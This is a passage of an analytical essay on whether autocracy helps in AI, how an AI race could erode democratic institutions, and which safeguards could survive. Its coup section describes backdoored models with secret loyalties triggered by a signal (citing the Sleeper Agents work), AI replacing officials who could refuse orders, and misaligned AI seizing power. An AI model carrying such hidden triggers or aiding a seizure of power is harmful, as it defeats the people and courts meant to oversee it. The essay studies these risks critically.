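A police contract brings money and contacts along with data, so this doesn't show that data made the difference. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) therefore compares police contracts with one another, calling a contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought more cameras per person than the median. More data could help a company's commercial work, because the company can use the same faces to train software for both police and shops. It could also hurt that work by keeping engineers busy with police software.

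On balance, the data helped. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-poor ones, a difference equal to 20.2 percent of their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, or 51.9 percent.

However, companies with data-poor contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products, compared with about 7.7 for the data-rich group. The extra footage therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the data-rich group's increase. The rest could come from money, reputation, the smaller amount of footage that any police contract provides, or growth that would have happened anyway.

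Both studies count products, so a minor app counts as much as a breakthrough. They also cover only facial recognition, so they can't show whether police orders drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. A 2021 version of the data study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman included a theoretical model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI can promote growth, but can also distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses. *AI-tocracy* found no sign of harm to other facial-recognition companies, but that doesn't rule out harm to the rest of China's AI industry.

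### From cameras to general models

Companies train today's general-purpose language models on text and code, much of it from the public internet, and then improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. Surveillance footage from streets would do little to help such a model prove a theorem or fix a bug. Building one requires chips, electricity, money and people who know how to run very large experiments.

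American companies also have plenty of personal data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and their conversations can show where the model fails. Data can cost more in a country where courts enforce copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. That is a lot for one company, but it is about 0.2 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026.

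Government data could matter more in medicine and mapping, but democracies can share such data too. Beraja and colleagues mention that Britain's National Health Service signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services, which Amazon needs non-public health data to develop. The Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes how China's advantage in robotics comes from its factories. A democracy with as many factories could collect the same data without monitoring homes or streets.

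The part of the loop in which AI strengthens the state carries over much better. Vanderbilt University's *Chinas Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells surveillance and censorship systems. The company's research teams were exploring how language models could analyze huge amounts of intercepted data, including location records. The documents describe research, so they don't prove that any police force uses such a tool. But reading everything that millions of people write used to take more censors than any state could hire, and a language model removes much of that limit. A government can download an open-weight model for this, so it doesn't need its own AI industry.

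Geedge's systems have reached Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, which fits a wider pattern. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home, and that their political institutions tend to get worse around the same time. The paper doesn't find the same pattern when these countries buy AI from the United States or other frontier technologies from China. The timing doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive might buy cameras for that reason. But it does suggest that foreign demand for Chinese companies' surveillance AI comes partly from other governments' wish for control.

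### Whether democracies can choose better ground

In a 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Tim Hwang accepted that autocracies might have easier access to data and more power to make people adopt AI. But governments can influence which methods advance fastest, so he proposed that democracies invest in methods that suit them. His list included AI that needs less real-world data, research on privacy, fairness and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), and work that makes AI less useful for social control.

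AI companies have since moved in the first of these directions, though mainly for commercial reasons. Good text was becoming scarce, so they turned to synthetic data, which models generate, and to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This weakens the argument that autocracies will win because they have more data. But it has not given democracies an advantage, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning very well and published its method. Techniques that need little data also help autocracies that have little surveillance data.

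Strong privacy guarantees still make AI models less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise during training so that the model reveals very little about any single record. Google said such methods produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. A democracy that required this technique for every model would give up far more than its present lead over China. The technique makes more sense for models trained on hospital records than for models trained mostly on public text.

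Hwang's hope of making AI less useful for social control now looks the least realistic. Lawyers and secret police can both use AI that summarises thousands of documents, and researchers can't easily improve that ability for only one group.

### What autocracy costs

Autocracy also hinders AI developers, most directly through censorship. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies were to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or harmful, which includes forbidden political content. Their models had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions on forbidden subjects, but no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones.

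Political training may make a model worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing secure code. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found serious security flaws in 19 percent of the results. When it told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against this kind of flaw, suspected a side effect of political training but couldn't prove it.

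Censorship probably does little overall harm to a model's abilities, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite China's shortage of chips. Distillation from American models may hide some of the harm, but if it were severe, the gap should still be wider.

Officials who fear punishment may also hide bad news. Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared countries' official growth figures with the brightness of their lights at night. In 2022 he estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so they would report real growth of 4 percent as 5.4 percent.

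This evidence is about economic statistics, and AI companies have less room to exaggerate, at least about models that outsiders can download and test. Failures are easier to hide in chip factories and secret military projects. Local officials in Wuhan backed HSMC, a chip factory with a planned investment of nearly $20 billion that collapsed before it produced any commercial chips. Companies in democracies hide failures too, but journalists and courts there have more freedom to expose them.

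Founders also face political risk. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, his financial technology company. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and Beraja and colleagues write that he was in detention. The share sale would have valued Ant at over $300 billion, but the company valued itself at about $79 billion when it bought back shares in 2023. New financial rules explain part of that fall, so the fall is only a rough measure of what political risk can cost.

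AI founders may be safer, at least for now. Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a regime that wants AI for political control can more credibly promise not to seize the companies that make it.

The best measurements concern talent. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but only 28 percent worked in China, while 42 percent worked in the United States. China's position is improving, since the share working there was only 11 percent in 2019. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

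Better pay and stronger laboratories also draw people abroad. India, a democracy, loses many of its best AI researchers as well, so autocracy can't explain all of China's losses. The United States could lose this advantage through its own policies. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work there.

### Whether China has "no guardrails"

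Donald Trump thinks Chinese companies have fewer rules to follow. "China has no guardrails, by the way", he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported him as claiming that China "had no such restrictions". In the same interview, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the United States far behind China.

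Trump's interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, immediately objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law there. The exchange took place in a broadcast of 8 November 2026, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

Chinese companies have to follow many rules on AI. Since August 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that might influence opinion. Regulators had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

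Further Chinese rules took effect in July 2026, covering AI services that imitate human companions. The December 2025 draft required companies to remind users they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a person step in if a user threatened suicide. California has had a similar law since January 2026, which requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows to be children. The Chinese draft also banned content that endangers national security, a term officials can stretch to cover criticism of the Party.

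| Where | Main duties for AI developers | Official check before public release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Register public services, keep out forbidden content, label AI output | Yes |
| European Union | Document general models, test the most powerful for serious risks, report serious incidents | No |
| California | Publish a safety plan for the largest models, report serious incidents | No |
| US federal government | No general AI law | No |

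Trump's claim is false as a general statement. Chinese companies need more official approval than American ones before launching a chatbot. Lautier notes that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws such as California's in court.

The claim is closer to the truth if "guardrails" means protection against catastrophe. China's 2023 rules exempt research and any service the public in China can't use, so a company can train as large a model as its chips allow, and use it internally, without registering it. The main Chinese guidance on loss of control, a framework from September 2025, is voluntary. Chinese developers therefore appear to have fewer binding duties on catastrophic risks than companies covered by EU or California law.

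We also can't tell from a rule's purpose how much it slows developers down. Making a chatbot refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre protects the Chinese regime, but it takes engineers' time and can delay a launch. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons protects everyone, and it also takes time. None of the rules in the table limits how much computing power a company may use for training. EU rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so they don't disadvantage only European companies.

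### What comes from the regime and what from the country

If autocracy itself gave a large advantage in AI, autocracies other than China should do well too. Russia does in facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues cite a US government test in which Chinese companies took the first four places, and Chinese and Russian companies together took five of the top ten. But no Russian company is close to the frontier in general models. Although Russia also watches its citizens, it lacks China's market, capital and number of engineers.

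A large population isn't enough either, because India has about as many people as China and no company at the frontier. China also has huge factories and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Part of this advantage may come from the regime, since an autocracy can build a power line faster when local people object, but most of it probably comes from decades of industrial growth. The American lead in computing power comes from export controls and the chip supply chain the United States shares with its partners.

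Autocracy helps China develop surveillance tools, sell them to similar governments, and order its own officials to use AI. These are serious dangers for people living under such governments, but they help China little in a contest over general models. A democracy that relaxed its privacy laws to keep up might get some more facial-recognition products, the effect Beraja and colleagues found in China. Building power stations and admitting foreign researchers would do more to improve its general models.

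## How a security race can weaken liberal institutions at home

A long rivalry can also change who holds power inside a democracy. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell considered what would happen if the great powers spent decades expecting war. Bombers could now reach every city, so governments would have a reason to organise whole populations for defence. Power would pass from businesspeople and elected politicians to "specialists on violence", such as generals and police chiefs. These specialists would direct work, control the news and replace contested elections with plebiscites. Lasswell thought this was likely but not inevitable.

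The Cold War tested his idea for four decades, and the United States largely avoided the outcome he described. Early on, many officials wanted universal military training and closer government direction of industry. Congress rejected universal training, and the draft ended in 1973. Military spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to about 5 percent in the late 1970s.

In the book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that the United States avoided becoming a garrison state during the Cold War because Americans resisted a strong central state. He adds that this resistance helped the United States win, because it left the economy freer to outgrow the Soviet one.

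The United States did not entirely escape this damage during the Cold War. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI secretly spied on and disrupted civil rights groups and other political movements. For three decades, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors obtained copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country. A Senate committee investigated both programmes in 1975 and 1976, and Congress then tightened its oversight. Elections and courts survived the Cold War, but the country took about 20 years to deal with abuses that officials had kept secret.

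### Which of Friedberg's causes still hold

During the Cold War, the government needed voters to accept taxes and conscription, and some of the resistance came from people who would have to pay or serve. An army of drones needs fewer conscripts, and private investors are paying for most of the AI build-up, so the government does not need Congress to approve a large tax increase.

The Constitution also divides power between Congress, the courts, the president and the states, but that division depends on people. A congressional committee has to learn about a programme before it can cut its funding, and a judge relies on officials to carry out orders. If AI replaces many of those officials, fewer people will be in a position to report an abuse or stop it.

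Private industry also restrained the state, because Washington bought most of its weapons from competing companies instead of making them itself. Private companies play an even larger role in AI, where they build all the leading American models. But there are only a few of them, so each has more power over the government than an ordinary supplier would, and the government has more reason to bring each under its control.

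Americans are still strongly suspicious of government. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, it had support from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Nuclear weapons also helped, because they let the United States deter a Soviet invasion without matching the size of the Soviet army. If nuclear forces can survive advanced AI, which looks likely for now, the United States still doesn't need to mobilise the whole country to be safe from conquest.

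So the weakest of these protections are the ones that relied on the state needing large numbers of people.

### How secrecy shuts out legislatures and courts

A rival can steal an AI model by copying a file, so a government has good reason to keep its best models secret. But secrecy also hides them from the people who are supposed to supervise the government. Only a few members of Congress may learn about the most sensitive programmes, and they can't discuss them with voters or most of their staff. Citizens can't easily sue over a programme if they can't prove it affected them.

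After 2001 the NSA secretly collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about both programmes. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection of phone records was unlawful, and within a month Congress voted to end it.

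In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Secrecy had therefore also protected a programme of little use.

An AI system would be harder to supervise than a database. To find out whether a model unfairly selects members of one party for tax audits, a committee would have to run it on many test cases rather than just read a memo about it. Outsiders can now test commercial models and read companies' published safety reports. They would lose much of that access if the leading American project moved into secure government facilities, as Aschenbrenner expected.

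### Surveillance becomes cheap

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 residents. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees.

An AI model could read far more text at a much lower cost. Suppose each of 340 million Americans produces 10,000 words a day in messages, searches and transcribed calls. That is about 13,000 tokens per person, the fragments of text that models process. If a small model can read a million tokens for 10 cents, it could read all of this text for about $160 million a year. The government would still have to get the data and act on the results.

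Such a system would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it would put 340,000 innocent people under suspicion. That would overwhelm investigators looking for a few spies, but a government that wanted to frighten its critics might accept the errors.

American law restricts some government surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI can make this data much more revealing, because a model can examine records that an analyst would never have had time to look at and combine them with other data about the same person.

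A race with China also gives officials a reason to watch particular people. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Several cases against academics collapsed, and critics said it had encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent. The department ended the programme in 2022. Fear of model theft could lead to a similar programme, at a time when many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China.

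### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders and officials to run the government. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup failed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They are concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are most likely to use such systems to seize power, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

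In one scenario, a president gradually replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI because rivals are doing the same. Each replacement saves money or makes the armed forces faster. Engineers design the AI systems to follow the chain of command, which seems reasonable while the commands are lawful. If the president later orders the systems to arrest the opposition, few soldiers or officials are left who could refuse.

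Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it or refusing to take part. The chance that they all take part and keep it secret is less than 1 percent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

AI systems could refuse as well, but copies of one model don't decide independently as 490 people would. Nearly all the copies will probably do what training has taught the model to do, whether that is to reject illegal orders or to obey whoever is in charge.

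A plotter could also give an AI a secret loyalty. For example, an engineer might train a model to behave normally until it received a certain signal, and then to serve the engineer. If developers used that model to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

Some evidence suggests that this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise by Anthropic, however, three out of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim. The successful teams had access to the model's internals or its training data, which outsiders usually lack.

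Davidson and colleagues' third worry is that only a few people might have access to the most powerful AI. One project could get far ahead of the others, and a handful of people inside it could control what the AI does. AI that improves itself could make both problems worse, because a small lead could grow quickly and the project would need fewer employees.

Such AI doesn't exist yet, and taking over a country would still require people or machines on the streets. Armed forces replace equipment slowly, so human soldiers will be able to refuse orders for many years. These are good reasons to doubt that a coup is close, but they are less reassuring about the long run, given Hegseth's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

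Plotters would also be taking a great risk, because misaligned AI could seize power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI in order to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it. This might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would put everyone else in danger.

Coups are also very rare in rich, established democracies. Davidson and colleagues can answer that these democracies have always depended on people who could refuse orders, so their record is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need such people. Still, an elected leader who wanted to stay in power would probably find it safer to weaken courts, the press and election officials gradually than to attempt a coup. Obedient AI would help with that long before it could carry out a coup.

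### Control by a few officials or companies

Governments depend on a small number of companies for the most capable AI. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines the dilemma this creates. If a government leaves companies free, they innovate faster, but they may build things it doesn't want or refuse to build things it does want. If it controls them tightly, it loses some of the expertise it needed them for.

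Johansen and Kruck expect rapid technical change to push governments towards giving companies more freedom, and rivalry with other states to push governments towards controlling companies. They expect "hard regulation", with strict rules, close monitoring and penalties, when both pressures are strong. By their account, the United States has moved between several approaches to autonomous weapons over the past decades without settling permanently on any.

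Democracy suffers if an unelected company decides how a country fights, or if a president can use the most powerful AI without anyone outside the government having a say. Four months after Johansen and Kruck's article appeared, each side in a dispute over military AI accused the other of something close to one of these extremes.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a security risk, and it granted Anthropic a top-secret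 facility clearance while they were in place.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

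At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A cloud provider that sold storage to the army, for example, would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

Apart from the insults in those posts, the government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. If Congress has made a military activity legal, a company that forbids it is making defence policy without being accountable to voters. Another company might use the same power to stop the Pentagon from helping an ally its executives disliked.

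Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that was true, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have led to either use that Anthropic feared.

There is also the practical argument that no commander wants to call a company for an exception during an attack. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed one. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that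 courts should review what the government does in the name of national security.

Answering for Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Reading the public posts and purchased data of millions of Americans might be lawful but still amount to mass surveillance. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

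That offer answers much of the government's argument about democracy. A company that refuses to sell something doesn't stop elected officials from buying it elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. But the offer would be a weaker answer if only one company had a model good enough for the job, because its refusal could then amount to a veto.

The government's response matters more for liberal democracy. It could have stopped at ending the contract, but it also tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military.

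### What the courts decided

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged them in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
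| Position in late November | Label struck down | Label in force, rehearing requested |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin didn't believe that people who feared sabotage would behave this way.

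She also found that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, change a model after delivery or switch it off. By then the government had accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it.

Three appeals judges in Washington considered a broader law, which covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's reasons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according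 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin and the Washington majority were partly describing different risks. Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon already has, but it can train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it would probably notice if a model refused a whole class of tasks, though it might miss a refusal that occurred only in rare circumstances. That risk is a reasonable worry when choosing a supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes office software for the army should stop buying from Anthropic.

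After the Washington decision, the government may be able to use this power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its 13 October petition for a rehearing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

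The government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

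Meanwhile, defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though the Washington ruling doesn't stop the rest of the government from using it. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon was close in September to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

The courts have been a check on the government in this dispute. They made it defend its decision in public, and Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only because it sued. But in April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges decide how the Pentagon gets its AI "during an active military conflict". That conflict may end, but officials could make the same argument for as long as an AI race lasts.

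Few companies could afford to fight as Anthropic did. It presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller company facing the same threat might drop its limits, and nobody outside the negotiations would know.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies have cited the race with China to oppose regulation. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that if they restricted facial recognition, American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook shut down its main facial-recognition system three years later over privacy concerns, and the United States still leads in AI.

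Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives more recent examples. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race. In its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

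The companies deny that this is merely an excuse. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate AI risks to national security. The head of the American Edge Project says that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. This argument has some merit, since complying with 50 different safety laws would be expensive, but it supports passing one federal law rather than having none.

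The claim about falling behind is weaker. SB 1047 would have covered any company offering a large enough model in California, including a Chinese one. China also requires an official check before many chatbots are released to the public, so an American testing rule would hardly have let Chinese companies compete without restrictions.

The lobbying's effect is unclear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main objection was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires safety plans. The industry has since put more money into elections. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised over $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes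 policies that it says would help China.

Others use the race to demand more government action. Anthropic has used it to call for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China when they asked for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

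Transformer isn't neutral either. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, and the article is harder on companies that oppose regulation. But its examples come mostly from public statements, which readers can check. The examples don't show that the companies are insincere, since an executive can both believe in the Chinese threat and profit from talking about it.

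Lawmakers harm democracy when they accept without question the argument that any delay means defeat. A lawmaker who believes this has no reason to ask how many months a safety test would take, or how far ahead China would be at the end of it, and so stops weighing the test's benefits against its drawbacks.

### How democracy indices rate the United States

The democratic-lead strategy assumes that the leading country will remain a liberal democracy. In March 2026 V-Dem, a research institute at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, reported that the United States no longer qualified as one, for the first time in more than 50 years. V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral democracy, which has meaningful elections but weaker protection for individual rights and weaker checks on the government. The American score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by about a quarter in 2025, and the country dropped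 from 20th to 51st place out of 179.

Freedom House, an American organisation, was much less alarmed. It still rated the United States "Free" in 2026 but lowered its score from 84 to 81 out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, has called the country a "flawed democracy" since its 2016 index.

The difference between a three-point fall in Freedom House's score and a fall of a quarter in V-Dem's shows how much depends on the method. V-Dem asks several experts on each country detailed questions and combines their answers statistically. Its index of liberal democracy gives a lot of weight to courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive, while Freedom House also counts many civil liberties that change more slowly. V-Dem's categories can also make a change look sharper, because a country that slips just below a threshold loses its label even if little else has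 changed. But a drop of a quarter is too large for the threshold to be the main reason for the bad result.

Critics also worry that experts become more pessimistic when the news is bad. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with measures that rely less on judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of the global decline that the ratings showed. Researchers at V-Dem replied that leaders now often weaken democracy in ways such measures miss, for instance by pressuring judges while elections continue. Little and Meng's study covers the years before 2025, so it can't show how far democracy in the United States has declined since.

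All three indices rate the United States as less than a full liberal democracy or as less free than before. The AI race is probably not a major cause, because most of the dispute is about how the president has treated Congress, the courts, the civil service and the press. But the country is acquiring powerful AI while the institutions that should control its use have already weakened.

It also makes Amodei's coalition harder to run. The United States was supposed to lead the coalition, but it would not currently qualify for membership if members had to meet V-Dem's standard for a liberal democracy.

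## Which safeguards could survive the competition

A safeguard against the abuse of AI at home faces two kinds of pressure. The government may want to escape it, and a foreign rival may gain from whatever it costs. Four questions help to judge whether a proposal could withstand both:

- Which abuse does it stop?
- Who enforces it, and can they do so against the government's wishes?
- What does it cost against a foreign rival?
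- Would it hold if the rival pulled ahead?

The table applies them to seven proposals. The judgements about cost are rough, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Safeguard | Abuse it stops | Who enforces it | Cost against a rival | If the rival pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on mass surveillance of citizens by AI | Government watching its critics | Courts and Congress | Very low | Holds |
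| Named person responsible for each use of force | Killings for which nobody answers | Military courts and Congress | Low for whole engagements, high for single shots | Holds only for whole engagements |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Officials using obedient machines to break the law | Congress, through funding | Low in civilian agencies, uncertain in combat | Holds in civilian agencies |
| Several suppliers and divided access | One office commanding every system | Congress and procurement officials | Moderate | Weakens, as pressure to merge grows |
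| Oversight by cleared legislators and judges | Secret programmes that break the law | Committees and special courts | Low | Holds if overseers can test the systems |
| Independent audits | Companies hiding dangerous faults | Regulators and courts | Days or weeks for each model | Holds if audits have deadlines |
| Emergency powers that expire | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Legislature | Very low | Holds if the powers lapse by default |

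### A surveillance ban and a rule on interceptions

In March 2026, Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also ban weapons that kill without human authorisation and keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026), she says that "we must win the AI race against China", but that winning requires limits on military AI. *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff followed in June with the HALO Act, which also seeks to limit domestic surveillance.

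The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI, as BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports. But the Pentagon can change those guidelines itself, while repealing a statute would take an act of Congress. The Wiretap Act of 1968 is a useful precedent because it makes most wiretapping without a warrant a crime, keeps the recordings out of court, and lets victims sue.

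An AI reading everybody's messages might find Chinese spies in American laboratories, as a defender of wider surveillance could argue, but it could also flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose the United States has 1,000 foreign spies, and the AI flags half of them along with one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 500 spies and 340,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 680 would be correct. At ten hours a case, checking them all would keep about 1,900 investigators busy for a year.

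Now suppose the investigators monitor only the 50,000 people with access to sensitive AI work, 20 of whom are spies. The same AI would flag ten spies and 50 innocent people, and one investigator could check them all in four months. This search would find fewer spies, but it would focus on those best placed to steal a model. A ban on mass surveillance could still allow this monitoring, with warrants or as a condition of employment.

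Requiring a person to approve each interception of an incoming missile weakens a defense much more, as it did for the base facing a drone swarm. Suppose a destroyer's crew has 100 seconds to stop eight missiles, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. She can approve six interceptions, and the other two missiles may sink the ship. If the missiles were twice as fast, she could approve only three.

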